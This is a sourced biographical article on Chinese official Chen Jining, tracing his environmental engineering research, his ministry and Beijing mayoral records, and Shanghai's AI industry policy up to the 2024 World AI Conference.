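# Chen Jining: from environmental engineer to Shanghai Party Secretary

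## Engineering training and the Tsinghua years, 1981 to 2015

Chen Jining (born 1964) is a Chinese environmental engineer and politician. He was president of Tsinghua University, Minister of Environmental Protection, Mayor of Beijing and, from October 2022, Party Secretary of Shanghai. On 24 November 2026, the state news agency Xinhua announced that the Communist Party's disciplinary body and its state counterpart were investigating him for suspected severe violations of discipline and laws (*Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing replaced him in the Shanghai post on 7 December (CNA, *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief*, 2026).

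Chinese institutions usually have two heads, a Party secretary and an administrative head, such as a city's mayor or a university's president. The Party secretary ranks higher. In *China's New Environmental Minister*, the political scientist Bo Zhiyue called Tsinghua's Party secretary, rather than its president, "the No. 1 boss". Chen therefore held the second-ranking post as president of Tsinghua and later as Mayor of Beijing, but the top post as Party secretary of Shanghai.

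The Politburo is the Party's leadership body. It had 24 members when the Central Committee elected it in October 2022. Seven of them form the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body. The Party secretary of Shanghai usually has a Politburo seat, as Bishop notes in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026), and Chen had one but never reached the Standing Committee. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) investigates Party members, including those on the Politburo, for corruption and disloyalty. It works jointly with the National Commission of Supervision, the state body that oversees public officials.

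### Degrees and the thesis on sewage treatment

Chen grew up in Gaizhou, in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, and entered Tsinghua in 1981, at 17, to study environmental engineering. He joined the Party in June 1984, took his bachelor's degree in 1986 and finished a master's in 1988. He also led his department's student committee of the Communist Youth League. In 1988 the government sent him to Britain, where he spent a year in the biochemistry department at Brunel University, then moved to the civil engineering department at Imperial College London in July 1989.

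China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials' careers, gives 1992 as the year he completed his doctorate, while Bo and *Chen Jining* (2025), an article in Imperial's student newspaper, Felix, give 1993, which is also the date on the thesis. Both dates may be right, because he probably finished the work and started a postdoctoral post in 1992, and the University of London awarded the degree the next year. He stayed at Imperial as a researcher until he returned to China in March 1998. According to his CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, he worked in Imperial's School of Medicine from 1994.

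Chen's thesis, *Modelling and control of the activated sludge process* (1993), concerns the most common biological method of treating sewage. Chen set out to explain why mathematical models had done so little to help treatment plant operators, and to develop a more useful one.

In the activated sludge process, sewage flows into a tank where blowers force air through it. Microorganisms consume the organic pollutants, using oxygen to turn part of them into carbon dioxide and part into more microorganisms. The microorganisms stick together in clumps called flocs, which sink in a second tank, the settler, while the clean water runs off at the top. Pumps return most of the settled sludge to the first tank to keep the microbial population there dense, and the operator removes the surplus. According to *A study of the effect of substrate composition on the microbial ecology* (Noble, 1997), 80 percent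 of Europe's biologically treated wastewater went through this process.

All of this depends on the flocs sinking. Sometimes thread-like (filamentous) organisms multiply, and the sludge becomes loose and light and settles badly or not at all. Engineers call this bulking, and Noble identifies it as the primary cause of process failure. A storm can disrupt the process much faster, because the extra water rushes through the settler and carries sludge out.

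The process is hard to model. The operator cannot control what arrives in the sewer. The organisms adapt, so a growth rate that fits the plant's behaviour in one month may be wrong in the next. Storms affect the plant within hours, whereas one species may take weeks to crowd out another. No routine instrument measures how much of each species is in the tank, the information an operator worried about bulking would most want. A model that covers all of this needs so many parameters that ordinary plant records are not enough to estimate their values.

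Chen argued that after two decades, dynamic models, which follow a plant through time rather than describe its average state, had achieved only limited success in control. The models were neither comprehensive nor fully reliable, and engineers lacked good algorithms for turning them into instructions for running a plant. So most plants still used conventional methods and were prone to sudden failure.

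He offered a remedy for each defect. For the models, he developed a systematic procedure for choosing a model's structure and estimating its parameters. He used it to build a model that represented several competing species instead of treating the sludge as a single mass, and that could simulate both bulking and normal operation. He fitted the model to field data from two English sewage works, at Norwich and at Davyhulme in Manchester. He acknowledged that it was over-parameterised, meaning that quite different sets of parameter values could match the records about equally well. He judged it good enough to simulate long-term behaviour and average short-term behaviour, and he was probably right.

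For control, he restricted himself to four levers that operators already had:

- the recycle rate, or how much settled sludge goes back to the aerated tank
- the wastage rate, or how much sludge leaves the system
- step-feed, the choice of where along the tank the sewage enters
- step-sludge, the same choice for the returning sludge

Simple controls such as the wastage rate can change which species survive. If an operator removes a tenth of the microorganisms every day, a species keeps its numbers only if it regrows by about a tenth every day, and slower-growing species gradually disappear.

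Chen used the model to compare ways of setting these levers during storms and during bulking. He compared conventional procedures, feedback controllers that react once a measurement is off target, and feedforward algorithms that act on a disturbance before its effects appear. He also examined how the storm and bulking strategies interfere with each other, which is a concern when both use the same levers. His main finding on abnormal behaviour was that the operator has to act as early as possible.

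Early action requires early warning, and here the missing measurements matter again. In a companion paper with his supervisor, Chen and Beck (1993), in *Modeling, Control and Online Estimation of Activated-Sludge Bulking*, simplified the model and combined it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities that nobody can measure directly. At each step the model makes a prediction, and the filter corrects it:

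new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement)

K is a weight that increases with how trustworthy the instruments are relative to the model. If the model predicts an oxygen consumption of 40 units, the meter reads 46 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 43. Because the model links oxygen consumption to the quantity of living organisms, the filter also raises its estimate of the organisms, although no instrument has counted them. In the thesis, Chen used such estimates to follow the growth rate of the biomass in real time and to explore whether they could help predict bulking.

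Chen and Beck pointed out that earlier bulking models had not been extensively checked against full-scale plants, and their use of routine data from Davyhulme was a step forward. But they tested the control strategies only in simulation, so the work does not show how much a real plant would have gained.

### Emission scenarios and regional planning

Back at Tsinghua, Chen's work shifted from single treatment plants to cities and whole industries. The four books on his Alpbach CV, from 2006 to 2010, are all about urban water, covering its management, water service reform, conservation and reuse, and the digital management of drainage networks. In 2007 and 2008 he also co-authored several papers on China's carbon dioxide emissions in the journal *Energy Policy*.

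One of these dealt with steel. Governments were discussing what should follow the international climate commitments that ran to 2012, and one option was to set targets by industry. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Scenario analysis on CO2 emissions reduction potential in China's iron and steel*, asked how much the Chinese steel industry could cut its carbon dioxide emissions and at what cost. They used LEAP, an energy accounting program. Such a calculation multiplies the tons of steel made by each production process by the energy needed per ton and the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, then adds up the results for all processes. A scenario is a set of assumptions about how those numbers change over time.

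The team ran three scenarios from 2000 to 2030: a reference case, a "Recent Policy" case and a more ambitious "New Policy" case.

| Scenario | Average yearly cut against the reference case | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Policy | 51 million tons | $9.34 billion |
| New Policy | 107 million tons | $80.95 billion |

The New Policy case roughly doubles the cut and costs almost nine times as much. It saves another 56 million tons a year for another $71.61 billion, so each additional ton costs about seven times as much as a ton in the first package, or roughly $43 against $6 if the costs cover thirty years. Wang and colleagues concluded that policies already in place would cut emissions cheaply and that going much further would be expensive. In the near term they favoured equipment that recovers waste heat and gas, such as dry coke quenching, which cools hot coke with gas instead of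 water. Over the longer term they expected more from changes in production processes and from larger, more modern plants.

A second paper applied the same method to five major sectors. In *Comparison of CO2 emission scenarios and mitigation opportunities in China's five sectors*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2008) found that emissions would rise in every scenario, but that existing and more aggressive policies could keep them an average of 201 to 486 million metric tons a year lower than they would otherwise be. Cai, Wang and colleagues also argued that other countries should recognise the "unilateral actions" China had taken since 2000. Chen was the third of six authors on this paper and the last of four on the steel paper. He was by then a senior university administrator, and the author lists do not show how much of the modelling he did.

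His largest project in these years was a strategic environmental assessment, which studies the environmental effects of a whole plan or a region's development before officials approve individual projects. Separate assessments of ten chemical plants on the same bay would miss the problem if each plant met its own discharge limit but together they released more than the bay could absorb. In early 2009 the Ministry of Environmental Protection decided to assess the development of key industries in five major regions. Chen led the expert group that integrated the results, and he submitted its report in the second half of 2013, when he was already president of Tsinghua. The work made him a familiar figure at the ministry well before he ran it. He also sat on the National Environmental Advisory Commission and was deputy chairman of the ministry's science and technology committee.

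In this research, Chen used statistical estimation, energy accounting and equations that describe biological processes. None of it was on artificial intelligence. Other engineers have applied neural networks to the activated sludge process, but his thesis used a model whose parts represent actual organisms and tanks. He did have long practice with computer models and their limits.

### From deputy head of department to president

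Chen rose quickly at Tsinghua. He returned in 1998 as an associate professor and deputy head of the environmental engineering department, and became its head in 1999 and a vice president of the university in 2006. Bo thinks Chen Xi, then the university's Party secretary and no relation, was probably behind that last promotion; analysts later spoke of a "Tsinghua network" around him. Chen Jining became executive vice president in 2007, took charge of the graduate school in 2010 and became president in February 2012, the youngest since 1949. In his inaugural speech he said that a university should form character as well as pass on knowledge.

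The main reform of his presidency changed how Tsinghua hired and kept its academics. It drew on the tenure track of American universities, under which new academics have a fixed period to prove themselves and then either receive a permanent post or leave. According to a detailed account by Tianjin University (2017), Tsinghua issued a general policy on 10 April 2013 and detailed rules on 24 April 2014. Each department then studied practice in its own field at home and abroad, wrote its own plan, put it to a vote of all its teachers and sent it to the university's leadership for approval. The reform was far more delicate because it covered most existing staff as well as new recruits. It also moved the power to judge academic work from administrators to committees of professors. The stated aim was to encourage long-term basic research while keeping it connected to the country's needs.

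By 15 January 2016, a year after Chen left, all 38 departments had approved plans. It is hard to tell how much of the reform was his own idea, because the standing committee of the university's Party committee passed the original policy, as its rank would suggest, and Chen was one of its members.

He was more visible in partnerships abroad. In October 2013 a group of Chinese universities led by Tsinghua chose the open-source software of edX, the online-course provider founded by Harvard and MIT, for a new Chinese platform called XuetangX. Chen helped announce the choice at a press event in Beijing, according to Open Matters's *edX open source platform chosen to power China's new online education portal* (2013). Tsinghua University (2014) reported in its newsletter that XuetangX had more than 170,000 registered users and over 160 free courses, some of them from MIT and the University of California,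 Berkeley. In May 2014 Tsinghua and Tel Aviv University agreed to set up a joint innovation centre, and Chen gave the keynote speech. A joint institute with Berkeley in Shenzhen was due to open before the end of that year, according to Lab Manager's *UC Berkeley and Tsinghua University launch research and graduate education partnership*.

The computing initiative most clearly linked to Chen is XuetangX, a teaching platform. His connection to data science at Tsinghua is looser. Zhang reports in *China Data Center Opened at Tsinghua* that Chen attended the opening of a university data centre as executive vice president, but that two deans directed the centre. The university founded its Institute for Data Science on 26 April 2014, during his presidency, with a master's programme in big data. Song (2017), a Tsinghua professor, reports in *New academic programs and changes in the curriculum to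 better prepare 21st century students* that 756 students from 28 departments had taken part in the institute's big-data training by April 2017. Song does not credit Chen with the idea, and a president's approval of a new institute is weak evidence of a personal interest in its subject.

Chen made his last public appearance as president on 27 January 2015, at a graduation ceremony for postgraduates. In a speech called "Choice and Perseverance", he borrowed a line from the former premier Zhu Rongji to urge the graduates to be bold and not to fear failure while they were young. The next day he moved to the Ministry of Environmental Protection, first as its Party secretary and a month later as minister.

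## Environment minister and Mayor of Beijing, 2015 to 2022

The Ministry of Environmental Protection had a poor reputation when Chen arrived. Zhou Shengxian had run it for a decade in which pollution became a major public grievance. In March 2013, 850 delegates to the National People's Congress voted against the proposed members of its environment committee, 120 abstained and 1,969 voted in favour. This was a large revolt for a national legislature that normally approves whatever the leadership proposes.

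Academics rarely became ministers. ChinaFile's *China's New Environment Minister Has Work Cut Out For Him* suggested that Chen's inexperience might help him, since many career officials had links to people under investigation for corruption. It also noted that Chen Xi, the former Party secretary of Tsinghua, was by then deputy head of the Party department that oversees appointments. But Chen Jining had little experience as an official outside Tsinghua, and as minister he would have to balance the interests of local governments, other ministries and large state-owned companies.

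### Under the Dome

On 28 February 2015, a day after Chen became minister, the former state television journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a 104-minute documentary about smog. She presented it mostly as a lecture, with visits to factories and interviews with more than 20 officials. In one scene, she and a government inspector found a steel producer breaking the rules, and months later it had still not paid its fines. Tan (2026), in *The political puzzle of Shanghai party chief Chen Jining’s rise and fall*, writes that the film exposed "the impotence of regulators in the face of powerful industrial interests". The film drew more than 150 million views in three days on Tencent alone.

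Chen watched Chai Jing's smog documentary on the evening of its release and sent her a message of thanks, according to Shine's *New environment minister praises former reporter's smog documentary*. The next day, at his first press conference, he praised the film and compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. He also conceded its main charge, that officials had not implemented the environmental laws properly, and said better regulations would still need vigorous enforcement, according to China Development Brief's *Minister of Environmental Protection doesn’t feel pressured by Chai Jing*.

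Within a week, the Party's publicity department ordered websites to take the film down. Chen did not mention it at another press conference on 7 March, during the legislature's annual session, and he stopped referring to it in public. He had little choice, because a minister cannot overrule the publicity department. But he did not change his diagnosis, and he spent most of the next two years on enforcement.

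### Fines, inspections and local governments

In February 2016 a Reuters journalist asked Chen what he could do about local governments and state-owned companies that did not want to listen to his ministry. Chen said the problem arose because the old law had been too soft, making it cheaper for a company to break it than to obey it, and because local governments interfered, according to a transcript from the State Council Information Office (2016).

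The revised Environmental Protection Law, in force from 1 January 2015, increased the penalties for polluting. Legislators had passed it in April 2014, so Chen's job was to apply it. Previously, a factory could pay a fine and carry on polluting. Under the new law, if a company ignores an order to stop, officials can impose the original fine again for each further day, so a fine of 100,000 yuan grows by 3 million yuan in thirty days. Officials can also seize equipment, halt production and pass cases to the police.

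Chen's ministry discussed the law's progress about every two months and published monthly enforcement figures, and the totals rose quickly. Xinhua's *China businesses fined 6.63 bln yuan for environment wrongdoings* (2017) gives the figures for 2016.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty decisions | 97,000 | 124,000 |
| Total fines | 4.25 billion yuan | 6.63 billion yuan |
| Rise in fines on the year before | 34% | 56% |
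| Average fine | about 44,000 yuan | about 53,000 yuan |

Daily fines were much heavier than ordinary ones. Officials imposed them in 715 cases in 2015, for a total of 569 million yuan, or about 800,000 yuan a case. They also seized equipment in 4,191 cases, restricted or stopped production in 3,106, and sent the police 2,079 cases for detention and 1,685 for suspected crimes. But inspectors caught 191,000 companies breaking the rules that year, so at most about one in 270 faced a daily fine. Most polluters still had little reason to fear the strongest penalty, and Chen acknowledged that full compliance was a long way off.

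The interference was harder to deal with. A city's environmental bureau depended on the city government for its budget and managers, and that government also wanted growth and jobs from the factories the bureau was supposed to police. Chen said companies had beaten some of his inspectors and locked others in, and that many inspectors had no uniforms or equipment.

In 2015 his ministry summoned the leaders of 15 cities for public reprimands and inspected 33 cities or districts. Provincial authorities inspected another 163 cities and suspended approvals for new projects in 20 places.

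Central inspections went further. Teams acting for the Party leadership and the cabinet examined the Party committees as well as the governments of whole provinces, starting with a trial in Hebei around the end of 2015. Chen's ministry did much of the work, but the teams' power came from the Party leadership, which mattered because provincial Party secretaries had no reason to defer to an environment minister. By the end of 2016 the teams had covered 16 of the 31 provincial regions, and they were due to visit the other 15 in 2017. China Daily's *All government-run EIA agencies become independent in China* (2017) carried a headline giving 2,682 as the number of officials held accountable.

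He also wanted to permanently stop local governments from obstructing environmental enforcement. Shine's *China to complete environmental supervision reform in two years* reports his plan to move monitoring and inspection from governments below the provincial level to the province. He promised a pilot within a year and completion before 2018. The reform was still at the pilot stage in January 2017, according to Zhejiang Online (2017), and he left the ministry before it was finished.

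### The assessment agencies

In China, a developer who wants to build a factory or a dam must first submit an environmental impact assessment, which officials then approve or reject. Many of the agencies that wrote these assessments belonged to the ministry or to local environmental bureaus. An official could therefore steer a developer towards an affiliated agency, which collected the fee, and then approve that agency's report. Chen compared this to being both referee and player.

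The corruption was already public when Chen took over. On 9 February 2015 the CCDI, which would investigate Chen himself almost twelve years later, criticised the ministry, finding that officials and their relatives had interfered in assessments and had even set up agencies to profit from them (Zheng, 2015, *Review agencies face tighter controls*). In March Chen promised that the ministry's own eight agencies would hand over their work to commercial companies that year. Local agencies had until June 2016, or the end of 2016 in the cities and counties of western China (Xinhua, 2015, *China's environment watchdog to exit from evaluation services*). In September he signed new rules on which agencies could qualify to write assessments and how the authorities would supervise them (Ministry of Environmental Protection, 2015, *建设项目环境影响评价资质管理办法*).

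He kept the promise. Chen said that all eight agencies and 140 local ones had cut their ties in staff, money and assets by the end of 2015. Of the local agencies, 87 gave up assessment work or changed their services, according to China Daily (2016). By the end of 2016 the total had reached 358, more than a third of China's 984 assessment agencies, and 179 of the 358 had set up independent companies.

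The separation removed the regulator's financial interest in the reports, but the developer still chose and paid the agency. Even an independently owned agency may lose its next client if it writes an unfavourable assessment. Jin Jiaman of the Global Environment Institute made this objection in Dialogue Earth's *China’s environment ministry launches anti-graft reforms*. She welcomed the change but wanted a non-profit expert panel to receive the money and carry out the assessments. Her criticism of the design seems right to me, though the separation was still worth doing.

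### The reorganisation of March 2016

The ministry had long managed pollution by the number of tons emitted. Since 2006, every five-year plan had set binding targets for cutting total emissions of certain pollutants, and in 2010 the ministry created a department to make sure provinces met them. A province could meet its targets by fitting scrubbers to its large power stations, even if household stoves, traffic and pollutants without a target kept the air in its cities bad.

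According to Chen's figures, China met all four of its emission targets for 2011 to 2015 ahead of schedule, but 265 of 338 cities failed the air quality standards in 2015. In March 2016 the ministry replaced its divisions for pollution prevention and total emissions with three divisions for air, water and soil. Li (2016), in *China's environment ministry unveils restructuring plan aimed at making it more effective*, described this as a possible move away from "largely meaningless targets".

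The new five-year plan had the same emphasis. It required an 18 percent cut in PM2.5, the fine particles that can enter the bloodstream, in cities that had not met the national standard. Average PM2.5 across the 338 cities fell by 6 percent in 2016, but the new divisions had existed for less than a year and probably contributed little to the decline.

### The winter smog

Chen's record was weakest in winter. By mid-November 2015, Beijing's average PM2.5 for the year was more than 20 percent lower than a year earlier, but six weeks of smog then wiped out much of the improvement.

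Chen explained that pollution mixes into a layer of air above the ground, and that the depth of this layer changes with the weather. On a good day it was 1,000 to 1,500 metres deep, but during the worst episodes it shrank to 200 metres and at times to 100. If the layer shrinks from 1,500 metres to 150, the same emissions produce about ten times the concentration. Heating also added roughly 30 percent to the region's emissions, and a ton of coal burned in a household stove released five to ten times as much pollution as a ton burned in a power station. Chen admitted that his ministry's measures had not targeted these winter sources well enough.

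Smog was bad again the next winter. On 9 December 2016 Chen reported a landmark year for smog reduction. Six days later, 23 cities received the highest pollution warning, according to Sixth Tone's *Pollution Levels Are Down, But Optimism Remains Low*. Zhejiang Online reported that the smog covered 1.88 million square kilometres, about a fifth of the country, at its peak on 20 December. In early January people shared photographs of a high-speed train that had turned brown on its way from Shanghai to Beijing. Global Voices' *Chinese Wonder If Smog Is Blackening Their Lungs* (2017) quoted a commenter who sarcastically thanked the Party and the government for such nutritious smog.

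On the evening of 6 January 2017, Chen took questions from 17 news organisations. He said he "felt guilty" about the air pollution and "wanted to reproach himself", according to China Daily's *Minister feels 'guilty' for air pollution* (2017). He defended the direction of policy, noting that average PM2.5 in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region had fallen by about 30 percent since 2013, but conceded that winter air had improved only slightly. A reporter asked when the air would be clean, and he declined to give a date because nobody understood the problem well enough to predict one.

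Dong Liansai, a Greenpeace campaigner, told Sixth Tone that the annual average hid a reversal. PM2.5 in the region was 12 percent higher between September and November 2016 than a year earlier. Dong and Chen could both be right, since the average for a year can improve even if pollution worsens in its last months. The longer-term improvement was real, and NRDC's *Tackling Pollution in China's 13th Five Year Plan* noted that NASA satellites had also detected a fall in particles over eastern and central China. But people judged the policy by the worst weeks, which had barely changed.

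In an interview with Zhejiang Online (2017), Chen cited expert estimates that emergency restrictions on factories and traffic had lowered peak PM2.5 in Beijing and nearby cities by 15 to 25 percent. Some local governments did not apply the restrictions. In March 2017 Chen called grassroots governments the "weak link" and had 18 teams searching the region for violations, according to *China admits it still has work to do in war on pollution* (Stanway and Heath, 2017). The teams concentrated on 400 places that produced about 40 percent of the region's emissions.

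At the January briefing, Chen had also given Beijing advice that he himself would become responsible for carrying out less than five months later. Kankan News reported that he advised the city to replace coal stoves on its outskirts, clean up small workshops, control dust and, above all, deal with dirty vehicles. He said one diesel truck over the legal limit polluted as much as 200 cars.

### Running Beijing under Cai Qi

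Chen became acting mayor on 27 May 2017 and mayor in January 2018. His predecessor, Cai Qi, had just become the city's Party secretary and was therefore Chen's superior throughout his term.

Chen and Cai faced their first crisis that autumn. On 18 November 2017, a fire in a crowded building in Daxing, a southern district where many migrant workers lived, killed 19 people. The city began a 40-day campaign against unsafe buildings, and officials forced tens of thousands of migrants out of their homes in freezing weather, often with very little notice. The campaign drew unusually open criticism from Chinese academics and lawyers, much of it aimed at Cai. Cai had the final say, but Chen shares responsibility for the evictions because he headed the administration that carried them out.

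Air quality was the clearest success of Chen's term. Beijing's average PM2.5 was 73 micrograms per cubic metre in 2016, the last full year before he arrived, according to Zhejiang Online (2017). It fell to 58 in 2017 and to 33 in 2021, his last full year, when the city met the national standard of 35 for the first time.

Chen cannot take all the credit. The 2017 target of 60 came from a 2013 national plan, and Cai, as mayor, had already announced ten sets of measures to reach it. Pollution also drifts in from neighbouring provinces, which were closing factories and replacing coal under national orders, and the weather varies from year to year. But Chen had worked on Beijing's air before he joined the city government. In early 2016 his ministry and the city agreed on 30 tasks, which included moving 400 villages off coal that year and ending household coal use across the city's plains by 2020.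 Pollution also fell faster between 2017 and 2021, by about 13 percent a year, than between 2013 and 2016, when it fell by about 7 percent a year. Chen probably deserves substantial credit for carrying out the policy, but less for designing it.

Mayors had less room for initiative during the pandemic because the national leadership set the policy of stamping out every outbreak. In February 2020 Chen visited companies in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, to check on their operations. In the spring of 2022 the city used mass testing and local closures to contain an outbreak, and avoided a citywide lockdown like Shanghai's.

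The Winter Olympics took place in February 2022 under these restrictions, with athletes and staff sealed off from the rest of the city. Chen had accepted the Olympic flag at the closing ceremony in PyeongChang four years earlier. Cai led the organising committee, and the International Olympic Committee gave Chen its Silver Olympic Order after the Games.

### Artificial intelligence becomes part of the job

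As minister, Chen was interested in data rather than in AI as such. Pollution forecasts were reliable for about three days, which didn't give cities enough time to prepare. In February 2016 he said the ministry was using big data to try to extend reliable forecasts to five days or even a week. In January 2017 he listed using big data as one of five principles for controlling pollution.

By early January 2018, when Chen was still acting mayor, Beijing's city government had issued a guideline that aimed to make the city a globally influential centre of AI innovation by 2020, according to China Daily's *Beijing’s AI industry to reach advanced level by 2020* (2018). As mayor, he was responsible for the policy, whether or not it was his idea.

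His most direct connection is with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that the city's science commission and Haidian District launched on 14 November 2018. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, reported that Chen attended the launch with Wang Zhigang, the national minister of science and technology. Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018) reported that the city issued an action plan for AI on the same day, covering basic research, shared laboratories, an open service platform and training.

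BAAI was the third institute of its kind in Beijing, after one for brain research and one for quantum information. It operated under rules for new research institutions that the city government had issued in 2018. About a year after the launch, its first head, Huang Tiejun, said in a speech reported by Huanqiu that the academy gave targeted support to selected scientists while respecting the interests of the universities and companies already involved. He said it also combined free exploration with organised work on major problems.

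Chen's deputy Yin Yong spoke for the city at that event and again at the academy's 2020 conference, which about 150,000 people watched online, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020). Chen's attendance at the launch shows that AI was part of his work by late 2018, but not that he directed the city's AI policy. When Chen left for Shanghai on 28 October 2022, Yin succeeded him as mayor.

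## Shanghai, the Politburo and artificial intelligence, 2022 to 2026

Chen joined the new Politburo on 23 October 2022, the day after the Party's five-yearly congress closed, and became Party secretary of Shanghai on 28 October. He replaced Li Qiang, who had moved up to the Standing Committee and became premier the following March.

Six of the Politburo's 13 new members had strong backgrounds in science and technology. They included Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun, who had worked in the space programme, and Li Ganjie, a nuclear engineer who had followed Chen as environment minister. Chen's field, environmental engineering, was less strategic than theirs, but he had led Tsinghua, the country's best-known technical university, and later served as mayor of Beijing.

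Shanghai is China's largest commercial city, and its Party secretaries often go on to the highest offices. The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026) notes that Chen had seemed a possible candidate for the Standing Committee in 2027.

Much of Chen's early work in Shanghai was reassuring foreign businesses after the lockdown of spring 2022. He addressed an investment conference on 6 April 2023, according to the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city's industry agency. In May he met Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. On 1 June he promised Elon Musk, whose company Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, a "long-term, stable, efficient and convenient" service policy and urged him to invest more, CGTN (2023) reported. Chen also met visiting American politicians, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo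 in August 2023 and a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer in October. A State Department photograph in Inquisitr's *China's disciplinary commission investigates Shanghai chief Chen Jining, 62* (2026) shows him across a table from Secretary of State Antony Blinken in 2024.

In May 2023, Chen called for an upgrade of Shanghai's waste-sorting scheme, following instructions from Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. Two months later, he told the city's Party committee that the leadership had put Dong Yunhu, the head of Shanghai's legislature, under investigation.

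### An AI industry already under way

Chen inherited Shanghai's AI policy. The city held the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2018 and opened the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a public research institute, in July 2020. Its regulation to promote the AI industry took effect on 1 October 2022, four weeks before he arrived.

The policy also had Xi's backing. The industry agency's *上海人工智能示范应用清单(2023)* (2023), a list of AI applications that the city wanted to encourage, described AI as one of three leading industries, along with computer chips and biomedicine, that the general secretary had tasked Shanghai with developing.

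The industry had grown fast before Chen could have had much effect on it. Xinmin Evening News (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, gave these figures:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 183 | 348 |
| Industry size | 134 billion yuan | more than 380 billion yuan |
| AI workforce | 100,000 | 250,000 |

The industry grew by roughly 23 percent a year over the five years, and Chen was in charge for only the last 14 months.

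Under Chen, Shanghai put more emphasis on large models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after his appointment, and Chinese cities began to compete for companies that could build something similar. The 2023 list put large models first among its "leading" applications and suggested uses in manufacturing, finance, medicine and education, provided they were safe and complied with the rules.

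Shanghai already had some developers of large models. At the 2023 conference, SenseTime, working with the Shanghai laboratory and several universities, presented InternLM, a model similar to ChatGPT, according to City News Service's *WAIC shines spotlight on West Bund as AI highland* (2023). MiniMax, another developer, is also a Shanghai company.

The city concentrated the newer companies in two districts. In Xuhui, a development called Mosu Space (模速空间) attracted nearly 100 start-ups, and more than 200 large-model companies gathered in the surrounding area, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's review of 2024. Pudong has a second cluster, which offers companies shared computing power and training data.

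By the end of 2024, 60 of the city's large models had completed registration, and a year later the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission put the total at 137. Since August 2023, companies have had to register such models with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The total therefore counts models that a regulator has cleared for release, and does not measure their quality or how widely they are used.

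Shanghai also launched an AI investment fund of about 22.5 billion yuan in July 2024. That December it set a target of more than 100 exaflops of AI computing capacity, or 100 billion billion calculations a second, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it announced 1 billion yuan in vouchers, including 600 million to help companies rent computing power. Renting chips is one of the largest costs for companies that train models, and American export controls had made the best chips hard to buy since October 2022.

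It is hard to say which of these decisions were Chen's. The municipal government and its agencies issued the plans, and none is known to have started with him. As Party secretary he outranked everyone who signed them, and the city could hardly have spent so much against his wishes. But because Xi supported the policy and ChatGPT was in the news, another Party secretary would probably have done much the same.

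### April 2025

The national leadership took a closer interest in AI in 2025. On 25 April, the Politburo held a study session on the subject. At these regular sessions, members hear a lecture from an expert and Xi then gives instructions. Xi called for self-reliance in chips and basic software and for AI to develop in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. He also warned of unprecedented risks and asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

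Four days later, Chen accompanied Xi on a visit to Mosu Space. Xi told Shanghai to aim to be among the leaders in both developing and governing AI. This widened Chen's task, because the city's AI policy had until then been mainly an industrial policy, with the conference as its showcase. The authority to regulate AI, however, remained largely with the national government.

### The World AI Conference, 2023 to 2026

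WAIC is both a trade fair and a series of forums. Shanghai hosts it jointly with central ministries and national scientific bodies, so the city's Party secretary is always one of the hosts. In 2024 the organisers added a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and the conference became a venue for Chinese diplomacy. As more senior leaders attended, Chen spoke less.

| Year | Most senior Chinese speaker at the opening | Chen's part in the opening | Main political result |
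|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chen Jining | Gave a speech | None |
| 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | Attended | Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance |
| 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Unclear | Proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Presided | Founding of the organisation |

Chen's speech at a ceremony on 6 July 2023 is his fullest known statement on AI. Beforehand, he toured the exhibition with Mayor Gong Zheng and looked at chips, large models and humanoid robots. Elon Musk spoke by video, and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun also took part.

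Most of the speech was about industry. Chen said that Shanghai needed AI "to empower all industries more than ever before" and that he wanted the city to become "an AI highland with greater international influence" (China Daily, *The World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023*, 2023).

Wenhui Daily (2023), another Shanghai newspaper, reported that Chen wanted the city to keep to long-term goals but set up a decision-making process that could adapt as AI changed. The city would support new algorithms, chip development, computing power and the collection of training data. It would also open more "application scenarios", a common term in Chinese policy for real settings, such as hospitals or factories, where companies can try out their products.

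Chen turned to safety last, saying that Shanghai would balance development with governance and openness with security, and would help to improve technical standards, safety guidelines and ethical norms for AI. He did not say which dangers the guidelines should address, who would write them or what would happen to a company that ignored them. A centre for testing and verifying large models was also launched at the ceremony. This was a more concrete step, but Wenhui Daily does not link it to Chen personally.

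Premier Li Qiang opened the next conference on 4 July 2024. He said that AI raised new problems in law, security, employment and ethics. He proposed closer cooperation on innovation, help for developing countries and common rules to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024). The ministry mentions Chen only as an attendee.

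The conference then issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which sets out general positions on safety, ethics, data, employment and international cooperation. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) summarises its aim as the "healthy, orderly and safe development" of AI. The declaration called for a positive response from governments but was not binding. It is named after Shanghai because the conference took place there, and there is no sign that Chen helped to write it. Business remained a large part of the event, with agreements worth more than 40 billion yuan.

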